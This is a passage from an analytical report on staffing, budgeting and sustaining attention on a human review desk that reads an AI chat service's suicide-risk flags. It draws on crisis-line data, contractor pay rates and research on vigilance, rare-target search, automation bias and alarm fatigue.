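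The ten-minute figure is probably the weakest assumption, because it covers only reading and deciding. Suppose ten cases a day also need forty minutes of phone calls each, as when a reviewer had to find the sister of the woman with her papers in order. That adds less than seven hours of work a day and raises occupancy from 67 to 81 per cent. But by the same formula, the mean wait nearly triples, from 8 to 23 minutes, and 11 per cent of flags wait over an hour. A company should time the whole case, including the calls and the record, before it decides that two seats are enough.

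### Reading the most dangerous flags first

A desk can also shorten the wait for urgent cases without hiring anyone. Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, answers people by urgency rather than in the order they write. Its founder, Nancy Lublin, compared the system in an interview with Wharton's Mack Institute to a hospital emergency room, where staff take a patient with a gunshot wound straight in while a child with a sprained ankle might wait an hour.

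Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that a viral Instagram post brought in a record number of texters on 1 December 2017. One wrote that they had just taken an overdose of lithium. The algorithm moved the message to the top of the queue, and a counsellor answered within 20 seconds. Ranking matters during a surge because an urgent message could otherwise wait behind many others, though one success doesn't show how often the algorithm ranks people correctly.

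On the invented service's busy night with three reviewers, flags wait an average of 27 minutes, whether urgent or not. If a fifth of the flags are urgent and reviewers always take those first, urgent flags wait about 3 minutes and the others about 32, while the average over all flags stays the same.

This benefit depends on the software identifying which flags are urgent. The organisation's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* defines imminent risk as suicidal thoughts together with a specific plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. The woman with her papers in order mentioned no plan, means or time. Even if a lower threshold had flagged her message, it would have gone to the back of the queue. A maximum wait would be a sensible addition, so that any flag moves to the front after, say, 40 minutes, whatever its score.

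### Languages, clinicians and handovers

Some skills are needed too rarely to justify a separate seat. If a tenth of the invented service's flags are in Spanish, reading them takes about three hours a day. A separate Spanish seat would need 6 FTE and be idle 87 per cent of the time. It is cheaper to hire bilingual people for the general desk and put at least one on every shift, though Spanish flags will still wait longer if only one of the two reviewers can read them.

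The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States has the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, the line normally transfers a call to a national backup centre if no local counsellor answers within two minutes, and a text or chat after five. The backup centres work only in English, so there is no limit on how long people who choose Spanish may wait. A chat company that operates in twenty languages should know which of them nobody on the night shift can read. Machine translation could help rank flags in those languages, but an oblique remark may lose its meaning, so a speaker of the language should make the final decision.

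Keeping clinicians on call is easier than having them staff a desk. Suppose ten cases a day each need six minutes of a clinician's time. That is one hour of work in twenty-four, which a clinician with a phone can do from home. The company has to pay for the standby time and set a limit on how long the clinician may take to answer. It also needs a second clinician to call if the first doesn't pick up.

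Night shifts are harder to fill, and their cases often take longer because relatives are asleep. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Holliday and colleagues, 2026) mentions extra pay for nights and weekends as one way to keep crisis counsellors. A company with offices in several time zones can instead send overnight flags to colleagues working in daytime, if they know the emergency services in the user's country and privacy law lets them read the chats.

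Cases that stay open across shifts need a handover. If a reviewer has left two messages for the woman's sister by 6:50 a.m. and her shift ends at seven, the next reviewer must know whom she called, what she said and when to try again. A fifteen-minute overlap at each of three daily shift changes takes 10.5 desk hours a week for two seats, or less than half an FTE. The outgoing reviewer should also name the colleague who is taking over each open case, because two people who share a case may each expect the other to make the call.

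Someone on the phone about one user shouldn't take another flag at the same time. Crisis lines sometimes let responders handle more than one written conversation at once. On the Veterans Crisis Line, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs, responders handled 5 per cent of texts and 7 per cent of chats alongside at least one other in the year to September 2025, according to GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026). Officials responsible for 988 point out that this shortens the time to answer. But Task & Purpose reported that GAO's auditors had earlier criticised the Veterans Crisis Line for not assessing whether the practice endangers veterans or wears out its staff.

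### What crisis lines need to answer quickly

Crisis lines are the closest real-world comparison for a review desk because they also have to respond within minutes at any hour. But people contact crisis lines on purpose and expect a conversation, so each contact takes longer than reading a transcript.

The 988 crisis line received about 7.4 million calls, texts and chats in the year to September 2025, 23 per cent more than the year before. Its network of more than 200 local centres answered 89 to 90 per cent of calls each month, after about 30 seconds on average. Waits for written conversations varied more, with monthly averages of one to nine minutes for texts and one to five minutes for chats.

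Part of the reason, officials told GAO, is that texts and chats last longer than calls, so counsellors take longer to become free. *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, published in early 2024, gives an average of 27 minutes per contact on the service for young LGBTQ people, with averages for individual channels ranging from 12 to 50 minutes. Some states also don't staff text and chat around the clock and rely on the national backup centres the rest of the time.

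Text and chat volumes surged in June and July 2024, and waits rose with them. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the monthly average wait for a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes.

988's administrator has built a dashboard that forecasts call volume, usually with daily updates. Centres enter their staffing every two weeks and can see where they will be short. A chat company can forecast its own flags in a similar way, and it can predict some surges because it causes them, for example by lowering the detector's threshold. Whoever makes such a change should first check with the desk that it has enough reviewers. For unpredictable surges, the company needs a list of people to call in and an agreed order for dropping other work, starting with the random sample.

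Local performance varies a lot around the national averages. In Vibrant Emotional Health's *July 26 988 In State Monthly Report* (2026), from the non-profit that administers the line, the share of calls that local centres answered ranged from 43 per cent to 99 per cent. A single average response time published by a chat company could likewise hide waits of several hours on a night shift or in one language.

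Matthews and colleagues surveyed the leaders of centres that answer the 988 crisis line in mid-2025, and 159 of 206 centres replied. Of those who answered the question about ideal staffing, 71 per cent said they had too few counsellors. About 89 per cent found it hard to get the resources to hire, and about 80 per cent found it hard to recruit and keep people. These are the leaders' own judgements, and leaders who want more money have a reason to report a shortage.

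The centres had an average of 34 counsellors, with 9 on a typical shift. If each counsellor worked 28 desk hours a week, 34 could fill nine seats for only 106 of the week's 168 hours. Some are part-timers or volunteers, so the hours covered would be even fewer. Many centres presumably have fewer counsellors on shift at night, though the survey didn't cover staffing by hour.

Centres that allowed remote work were less likely to report trouble recruiting (76 per cent, against 89 per cent of those that didn't). Letting reviewers work from home would give a chat company more candidates for night shifts, but they would read users' most private conversations in places the company can't supervise. Matthews and colleagues also cite a study in which volunteers who worked far fewer hours than paid staff were less likely to work out a plan with a caller in imminent danger, and more likely to send emergency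 services without consent. This is a reason to be cautious about using reviewers who work one shift a fortnight, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In the year to September 2025, the Veterans Crisis Line received about 1.27 million calls, texts and chats and answered 99 per cent of the calls within 20 seconds. It had 1,149 responders in April 2026, so each handles roughly 1,100 contacts a year. The invented service's 12 reviewers would each handle about 5,900 flags a year, more than five times as many. Reading is quicker than talking, and a one-hour target needs less spare capacity than a 20-second one, which partly explains the gap. But the gap is wide enough that a company should test its ten-minute estimate on real cases before relying on it.

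### What a crisis contact costs

NACo's *Fund local crisis response efforts*, a lobbying page from the US National Association of Counties, puts federal funding for the 988 crisis line at $535 million for the 2026 fiscal year. If contacts stayed at the previous year's 7.4 million, that would be $72 per contact. If they grew by another 23 per cent, it would be $59. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees 988, counted more than 8 million contacts in calendar 2025, which is between those two volumes. Federal money also pays for technology and training, and states add funds, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a conversation costs.

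A second estimate comes from Alabama. Vibrant Emotional Health's *2025 988 state funding and appropriations report* (2026) lists a state appropriation of $4.0 million for the 2026 fiscal year. From the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2025) to its *988* (2026), the running total of contacts rose by 42,772 in the eleven months to June 2026, a rate of about 46,700 a year. That is $86 of state money per contact. In June 2026 the state's centres answered 93 per cent of contacts themselves, after an average of 17 seconds.

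Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5762* (2026) requires the state to fund its crisis centres at a level expected to achieve an answer rate of at least 90 per cent, based on predictions of call volume and cost per call. A chat company can also start from the service it wants by choosing a maximum wait, using the Erlang formula to find the number of seats, and then working out the cost. A company that starts with a fixed budget is in effect choosing how long users wait, perhaps without knowing it.

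### What reviewers earn

At $50 an hour, one FTE costs $104,000 a year and 12 cost about $1.25 million. The service handles 3.65 million conversations a year and flags about 70,800 of them, so selective review costs $0.34 per conversation, or $18 per flag. The detector flags 95 real cases a day, which brings the cost of review to about $36 per real case.

The rate of $50 matches what some companies pay people to judge AI answers. Mercor's *Content Reviewer* (2026), a job advertisement from a firm that recruits contractors for AI companies, offers the same amount. Mercor also organises the work for Project Lily, where at least one reviewer earns slightly more. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary of the 404 Media investigation, says this pay is well above the average for similar content moderation. Business Insider's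 *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* reports a minimum of $50 for Project Stagecraft, in which 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers have written realistic work tasks for ChatGPT to learn from.

Other contractors earn much less. DataAnnotation, which hires people to evaluate chatbot conversations among other tasks, advertises rates from $20 an hour. A listing on OpenTrain AI offers a fixed $7 for reviewing conversations with an AI assistant, whatever the applicant's experience. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported even lower pay for workers who helped make ChatGPT safer.

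The table applies these rates to the invented service. The clinician rate is an assumption that a company should replace with local quotes.

| Hourly rate | Example | Two seats, per year | Per flag | Reading every conversation, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | OpenTrain AI | $0.17 million | $2.50 | $6 million |
| $20 | DataAnnotation's lowest rate | $0.5 million | $7 | $17 million |
| $50 | Mercor | $1.25 million | $18 | $43 million |
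| $100 | Assumed rate for a clinician | $2.5 million | $35 | $87 million |

None of these contractor rates is for safety review. DataAnnotation tells workers they can choose when and how much to work. That suits rating but leaves nobody responsible for the desk at 4 a.m. A safety reviewer has to work fixed shifts, remember earlier cases and sometimes decide whether to call the police. A company that pays $7 for this work would probably attract fewer people with relevant training and lose them sooner.

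Recruiting firms' fees and employers' taxes and benefits add to the hourly rate. But a company that pays contractors only for time at the desk avoids the cost of shrinkage. Two seats would then cost $876,000 at $50 an hour, and the workers would go unpaid during breaks, holidays and illness. That saving may not last if reviewers come to work ill or skip the breaks they need.

### A fuller budget

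Reviewers' pay would make up a little over half of the desk's cost. The budget below uses the Veterans Crisis Line's figures for supervisors and turnover. The other amounts are assumptions, rounded to the nearest $5,000.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 12 FTE at $50 an hour | $1,250,000 |
| Taxes and benefits | 20% of reviewers' pay | $250,000 |
| Nights and weekends | 20% extra for 88 of the week's 168 hours | $130,000 |
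| Supervisors | 2 at $70 an hour | $290,000 |
| Clinician on call | $20 an hour on standby, plus one hour of work a day at $100 | $210,000 |
| Replacing leavers | 2 a year, each with eight weeks' paid training and $5,000 of recruitment costs | $40,000 |
| Counselling for reviewers | $3,000 each | $35,000 |
| Review software and secure storage | Fixed contract | $60,000 |
| LLM judge | One cent per conversation | $35,000 |
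| **Total** | | **$2,300,000** |

This comes to $0.63 per conversation, or about $32 per flag, which is still well below the $59 to $86 cost of a contact with a crisis line.

The Veterans Crisis Line had 132 supervisors in April 2026, or one for every 8.7 responders. The supervisors do more than answer questions, because the line also monitors contacts and scores them against 48 standards. At that ratio, 12 reviewers need 1.4 supervisors, so the budget includes two. Two people can't cover every hour, so an experienced reviewer has to lead the night shift.

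Turnover on the same line was 18 per cent in the year to September 2025. At that rate, about two people would leave a desk of 12 each year. The cost of training replacements is small compared with the effect of being short-staffed. If each replacement takes four months to hire and train, the desk is short by two-thirds of a person on average, so the company should employ nearly 13 people to have 12. Turnover may also have several causes. Some officials interviewed by GAO blamed uncompetitive pay and round-the-clock hours as well as stress, and a company can change pay and hours fairly easily.

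The cost of the LLM judge depends mostly on how often it reads. Reading a finished conversation once costs one cent. To catch danger while a user is still typing, the judge has to reread the conversation after each message. For a conversation of twenty messages, this costs roughly ten times as much, not twenty, because the early readings are short. That brings the annual bill to nearly $400,000. Running the judge four times on every conversation, as in the Ash audit, would multiply the cost again. A small classifier that passes only suspicious conversations to the judge avoids most of this cost, but the judge won't read any that the classifier misses.

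### The price of finding one more case

Reading all 10,000 conversations takes 1,667 hours a day. That is 11,667 hours a week, or 417 FTE at 28 desk hours a week each. At $50 an hour, the reviewers' pay comes to about $43 million a year, or $12 per conversation. This assumes that they always have something to read. At a more realistic occupancy of 90 per cent, the company would need 463 FTE.

The company would pay $42 million a year more than it would for selective review to find the 5 cases a day that the detector misses. That is about $23,000 for each additional case, if readers recognise every one. If they recognised only half of all real cases, the company would spend 35 times as much as it would on a desk that reads flags attentively, and would find fewer cases.

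Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 is a far cheaper way to find most of the same people. At 0.5, the detector produces 594 flags a day, which take 99 hours to read. Four seats provide only 96 hours, so the company needs five seats and 30 FTE. The mean wait would be about 7 minutes, slightly shorter than before. Reviewers' pay rises by $1.9 million a year and the desk sees 4 more real cases a day, which works out to about $1,300 for each additional case.

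But some cases are not suicides, and some reviews don't prevent harm. If reviewers can help in one additional case out of fifty, preventing one harm costs about $64,000, which still compares well with the cost of many other ways societies save lives. By the same reasoning, reading everything would cost over a million dollars per prevented harm. A company with $42 million to spend on safety could probably do more good by improving its detector and the model's answers.

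### At the size of ChatGPT

OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Giving each of them one ten-minute review would take 200,000 hours a week. If each worker spends 28 hours a week at the desk, that requires about 7,140 full-time equivalents, whose pay would total about $740 million a year at $50 an hour.

This would be enough only if software picked out exactly those users. If it were as precise as the invented service's detector, about half of the cases reviewers read would be false alarms, and the company would need about 14,600 FTE and $1.5 billion a year. Neither figure includes staff to phone the users or their relatives. The Veterans Crisis Line has more than a thousand responders and handles about as many contacts in a year as ChatGPT would produce in a week.

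A company of this kind doesn't have to read all of those conversations, since many users may already be getting help and a crisis message from the model may be enough for some. It could spend less by sending reviewers only the conversations that suggest danger within a day. If one in fifty did, the 24,000 reviews a week would require 143 FTE and cost $15 million a year, not counting false alarms and overheads.

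OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to show how close it comes to any of these numbers. It describes the team that reviews Trusted Contact cases only as small, and hasn't published the team's exact size, shifts, languages or budget. It also hasn't disclosed how many people investigate threats to others. The figures for Project Lily and Project Stagecraft don't help, because those contractors work on training the model. Grow Therapy hasn't disclosed how many clinicians read its conversations, and no large chat company appears to publish what it spends on safety review.

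Fifty full-time reviewers who were never idle could complete 8,400 ten-minute reviews a week, enough to cover 0.7 per cent of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate. Unless OpenAI's teams are far larger than its description suggests, nearly all of those users get a response from software alone.

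## Why reviewers miss cases

A company can hire enough reviewers to open every flag within the hour and still miss cases. Suppose that at 4 a.m. a reviewer opens the conversation of the woman who said her papers were in order, and closes it as a remark about job applications. The reviewer's manager will probably blame fatigue, but that word can refer to several different problems. The reviewer's attention may have dropped after hours of reading, or she may have stopped expecting to find a real case. She may have trusted a low score from the software, or learned to close flags quickly after a night of false alarms. A half-hour break would help with attention, but it wouldn't make real cases more common or the detector more accurate.

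Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who watched radar-like displays, searched images of baggage or breast tissue, or dismissed warnings about drugs. It suggests what might go wrong when people review chat logs, but it can't be used to determine how often they miss cases.

### Attention falls over a long watch

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Britain's Royal Air Force noticed it during the Second World War among radar observers looking for German submarines, and asked Norman Mackworth to study it.

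In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move a fixed distance around a blank dial every second and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, according to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, so 1 per cent of the movements were signals, the same base rate as in the invented service. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered fully. A phone message urging participants to try harder also sharply improved performance, but telling them to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference.

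Researchers still disagree about why observers miss more signals the longer they watch. Observers may become worse at telling signals from harmless events. They may tell the two apart as well as before but require more evidence before reporting a signal, which psychologists call a stricter criterion. Or their minds may wander, so that they briefly take nothing in.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this dispute over 75 years. Early studies mostly found a stricter criterion. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that the ability to tell signals from non-signals usually fell too. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss is a statistical artefact. Observers in easy tasks raise hardly any false alarms, so when they become stricter, only their correct detections can fall, which looks like a loss of ability. In their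 experiment, people picked out four-legged animals from a stream of words. When the researchers compared the targets only with similar words, such as other creatures, they found a stricter criterion and no loss of ability. Other researchers have disputed their argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far if applied to every task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the most recent analyses only a stricter criterion and lapses of attention reliably predict the decline.

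A break can end a lapse in attention, but as soon as reviewers return to work, they may go back to requiring stronger evidence before flagging a chat.

Reading a transcript also differs from watching Mackworth's clock. The pointer's double jump is over in an instant, while a transcript, like the medical images discussed in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. She can reread a line that puzzled her, but she won't know to return to one she skipped without noticing. Mackworth's pointer moved 3,600 times an hour, while a reviewer opens about six conversations in that time. Detection tends to be worse when events come faster, even if the share of signals stays the same. In some experiments with many sources to monitor, people's detection showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout.

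The half-hour limit that Scult and colleagues cite as a reason not to read every AI output comes from a very different task. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* leaves open how far such findings apply to office work, such as going through email. Reviewers who read for hours probably do get worse, but not necessarily after half an hour.

### Rare cases are easier to miss

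Searchers tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. It can affect someone who has just started work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In other laboratory studies, untrained searchers have missed 40 per cent or more at a prevalence of 10 per cent or below. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect.

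Searchers can miss more targets without getting worse at recognising them. Suppose a reviewer gives each conversation a suspicion score. Harmless conversations average 0 and real cases average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If she reports every conversation that scores above 1.5, she misses 7 per cent of the real cases and wrongly reports 7 per cent of the harmless conversations. If she reports only those above 2.5, she misses 31 per cent and wrongly reports 0.6 per cent. Her ability to tell the two groups apart hasn't changed, but her miss rate has risen about as much as that of Wolfe's searchers.

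A reader who wants to make as few mistakes as possible is right to become stricter. If a share *p* of conversations are real cases, she should report one only when

A reviewer who weighs misses against false alarms would flag a chat only when (how much likelier its wording is in a real case than in a harmless one) > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (how bad a false alarm is / how bad a miss is), where *p* is the share of chats that are real cases. The rarer real cases are, the stronger the evidence this reviewer needs before flagging a chat, and the more likely they are to miss a real case with ambiguous wording.

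If both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is about 1 for the invented service's flagged conversations, half of which are real cases, and 1,960 for its unflagged ones. But a false alarm at this stage takes ten minutes of a colleague's time, while a miss may lead to a death. If a miss is 1,960 times as bad, the reader should be no stricter with unflagged conversations than with a balanced queue in which both mistakes are equally bad. Searchers seem to adjust for how rare cases are without accounting for how much worse a miss is.

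Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Expertise made no reliable difference. The 1.8 figure is probably too high, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which can be a sign that journals didn't publish weaker results. Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1 per cent, the range in which most safety review takes place.

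The shift was much larger when the experimenters told searchers after every image whether they had been right. Someone who hears "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times learns not to expect anything. Without such feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes drift the other way and start counting milder examples as what they are looking for. A reviewer both searches a transcript for a revealing line and classifies the whole conversation, and she rarely learns how a case turned out. After weeks of harmless conversations, she might overlook an oblique threat or start to see danger in ordinary sadness. None of the pooled studies used transcripts, so they don't show which is more likely.

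Motor habit may partly explain why people miss rare targets. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, searchers who keep giving the same answer can start to give it out of habit, before they have finished looking. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff found that many misses of rare targets disappeared when searchers could correct their last response. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later work has found the tendency to miss rare targets hard to eliminate. Motor habit seems less likely to matter when each case takes ten minutes than when it takes a few seconds.

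Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials. If they are right, rarity causes some misses by making the work dull, and its effect overlaps with the vigilance decrement more than the separate names suggest.

### Reviewers may trust the software too much

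Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in aviation and monitoring found that people both overlooked problems the system hadn't flagged and acted on wrong advice. A reviewer might skim a conversation because its risk score is only 0.3, or escalate a novelist's murder scene because its score is 0.95. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

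*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) gives a rough measure of the problem from an experiment on checking AI output. Five in-house reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements with the findings of AI judges on the screen. They accepted 75 per cent of the findings about how the product looked, while people who labelled the ads without seeing the findings agreed with only 46 per cent. If those labels are right and cover comparable ads, 54 of every 100 findings were wrong, and the reviewers accepted at least 29 of those. The true number could be lower, because the labellers may have overlooked some faults that the AI judges found.

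In the same experiment, the software also had a benefit, apparently making a lenient reviewer more thorough. This reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the judges' findings were hidden, but 59 per cent of scenes when they were visible, close to the others' 64 per cent. The software also made the reviewers look more consistent, so a high kappa among people who have all seen the same score may partly measure their shared trust in it.

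Task design can make the bias worse. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. A review form could have the same effect if reviewers can close a case with one click but must write a paragraph to escalate it, so both decisions should take about the same amount of writing. In the experiment, people's attitude to AI predicted their accuracy better than any demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors. A company could encourage some scepticism by showing new reviewers real cases that its detector scored near zero.

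Other studies suggest that people can also trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0 per cent among the public and 3.9 per cent among the cadets, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A reviewer who dismisses a correct flag is rejecting correct advice, which is the more dangerous of the two mistakes on a safety desk. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people moderated conflicts between a powerful and a weaker party. Without help, they tended to favour the powerful party. AI suggestions reduced most of their biases but strengthened one and introduced another.

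The strength of the bias may also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four without it tested experts on work that fitted their jobs. These findings seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about experts. They also suggest that permanent staff who know the cases matter would check the software more carefully than contractors paid a few dollars per conversation.

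### False alarms teach people to dismiss warnings

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. Hospitals have the best data on it because their prescribing software records every warning a doctor overrides.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much to process and too little time to separate useful warnings from useless ones, or they may stop responding to a particular warning because they have seen it so often. Both would fit earlier findings summarised in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. Clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30 per cent with each additional alert during a patient's visit, and by 10 per cent when the share of repeated alerts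 rose by 5 per cent. If the 30 per cent decline compounds, three additional alerts would cut acceptance by about two-thirds.

Doctors in one emergency department overrode 64 per cent of 102,887 medication alerts, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3 per cent in 2004 to 87.6 per cent in 2013, and attributes the high rates to alerts that aren't specific enough.

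But doctors can be right to override an alert. If nine alerts in ten are irrelevant, a careful doctor will override nine in ten. The emergency doctors also didn't dismiss alerts blindly, overriding 57 per cent for the most severely ill patients and 69 per cent for the least ill. An override rate doesn't show how many of the dismissed alerts were correct, so it can't measure the harm from alarm fatigue.

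On the invented service, about half of the flags are real at a threshold of 0.7, so reviewers have good reason to take each one seriously. At 0.5, only one in six is real. Lowering the threshold brings in 4 more real cases a day, but the earlier argument for doing so depended on reviewers staying equally careful. If they wrongly close 10 per cent of the 95 real cases at the higher threshold, they catch 85.5. At the lower threshold there are 99 real cases, and reviewers catch only 85.1 if they wrongly close 14 per cent. A rise of four percentage points in reviewers' miss rate therefore cancels the whole benefit. A company that lowers its threshold should check that rate before and after, as well as the detector's.

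### Where the invented service would lose cases

These causes affect some parts of the reviewers' work much more than others. The table assumes ten minutes per conversation.

| What the reviewer reads | Share of real cases | Average reading time per real case |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 49% | 20 minutes |
| Near misses, scoring 0.5 to 0.7 | 1% | 17 hours |
| Random unflagged conversations | 0.05%, or 1 in 1,961 | 327 hours |

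A reviewer of flags sees a real case about three times an hour, which is not much like Mackworth's clock. Someone who reads only random unflagged conversations for 28 hours a week would wait nearly three months for one. Such cases are twenty times rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment. Attention is therefore hardest to sustain when reviewers are looking for cases the detector missed. Those cases are probably also harder to recognise, because a person may also miss wording that was too indirect for the detector.

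If reviewers missed cases at the rates in Wolfe's baggage task, they would miss 7 per cent of the 95 flagged cases, or six to seven a day, which is more than the 5 the detector misses. The service would catch 88 of 100 cases. If reviewers read all 10,000 conversations instead, real cases would make up 1 per cent of their reading, and at a miss rate of 30 per cent they would catch 70. On these borrowed figures, Scult and colleagues are right that reading everything makes a service less safe. That conclusion depends on whether people miss danger in text as often as they miss weapons in pictures, which a company would have to measure with its own reviewers.

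The daily random sample has the same weakness. If readers miss 30 per cent of real cases, the detector could be missing up to 70 cases a day rather than 49, even when readers find none in a sample of 600. Readers may well miss a larger share at a prevalence of 1 in 1,961.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for falling attention. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Both results come from people watching dials and lights. On an ordinary day, reviewers of flags are busy only two-thirds of the time and already have gaps between cases, so extra breaks would matter most on a crowded night shift. A five-minute break every half hour would take 8 of the desk's 48 daily hours. Reviewers can spare that time at normal volumes but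 not when the queue is already growing, so the company has to allow for breaks when it sets the number of seats.

Rotating reviewers between tasks extends the same idea. A reviewer could read three unflagged conversations, then switch to flags, phone calls or records. This costs almost nothing, and letting one person read only the random sample all day would be foolish. But the break experiments tested rest and interruption, and switching from one transcript to another may not refresh a reviewer.

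Mixed queues address the rarity of real cases. The service could mix its 20 random conversations and 20 near misses with the 194 flagged ones, without marking which are which. About 41 per cent of the 234 would then be real cases, and reviewers would have no reason to read an unflagged conversation less carefully because they couldn't tell it was unflagged. A new flag would sometimes wait up to ten minutes behind a sampled conversation, which still fits within a one-hour target.

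The evidence for mixing comes from image search. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that they also increased false alarms. In vigilance studies, people who trained with frequent signals also did better later, even when signals became rare. New reviewers should therefore probably start on flagged conversations. Adding seeded cases, which are test conversations with a known answer, would further raise the share of real-looking cases, but there is less evidence that this reduces misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such trials didn't improve detection over having two people read each image.

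Mackworth found that telling observers how they were doing reduced the decline in their attention, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes searchers less willing to report a target when targets are rare. A desk could avoid most of this conflict by discussing missed cases with reviewers every week and not confirming each harmless case as they close it. In some experiments, falsely telling searchers that they had missed targets made them more willing to report them. No company should try this on a crisis desk, because it would mean falsely telling staff that they had overlooked a suicidal person.

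Hiding the machine's score until the reviewer has judged the conversation should reduce automation bias. The software can still use the score to decide which conversation comes first. The reviewer reads the conversation, records a level, and only then sees the score and the passage that triggered it. She can change her verdict, and the record keeps both. She still gets the help of an accurate score, which matters because people also reject correct advice. Hiding the passage may slow her down if the relevant line is buried in a long conversation, so for urgent flags the software could highlight the passage from the start without showing the score. The evidence is indirect and comes partly from video advertisements, but the change is easy to make, and a company can test it by hiding the score for a random half of its cases.

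An independent second reading is probably the most useful remedy on the list. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) reports that pairs of operators detected more targets than single operators. Wolfe's pairs, who searched together, didn't find more rare targets, which suggests that the two readers should work separately. If first readers recognise nine in ten real cases, as in the earlier example, rereading all 108 closed conversations takes 18 hours a day. That requires a third seat, which costs $624,000 a year at $50 an hour. If second readers also recognise nine in ten, they recover about 3,100 cases a year at $200 each. If they tend to miss the same kinds of cases as the first readers and recognise only half, each recovered case costs about $360. Both figures are far below the $1,300 per additional case from lowering the threshold.

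Real cases are rare for second readers too, making up only one in eleven closed conversations. These readers would also know that a colleague had found nothing in the conversations. The company can reduce both problems by mixing in some conversations that the first reader escalated.

The evidence for limiting cases per hour is mixed. In vigilance experiments, people detect less when events come faster, which is a reason to avoid quotas that reward speed. But forcing searchers to slow down didn't help in Wolfe's tests, although Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay made searchers less strict. A fixed minimum time could also backfire if reviewers wait for the timer to run out. It seems better to set no speed target and to have a colleague reread any long conversation that a reviewer closed within a minute or two. The software should also let reviewers reopen a case they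 have just closed without explaining why. Fleck and Mitroff's result came from image searches, but an undo button is easy to add, and a reviewer might reconsider a case after closing it.

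## Distress and burnout among reviewers

A reviewer who takes every scheduled break can still lose sleep over what she has read. On the hypothetical service, 12 reviewers share 95 real cases a day, so each reads about 2,900 a year, or more than ten every working day. Many involve people who want to die or to hurt someone.

A reviewer's distress can harm users too. *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing* (Kitchingman, Caputi et al., 2018) cites a survey in which 60 per cent of psychologists admitted practising while too distressed to be effective. A reviewer in that state may close a case because she can't face another one, and her manager may notice only her speed.

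### What the work can do to a reader

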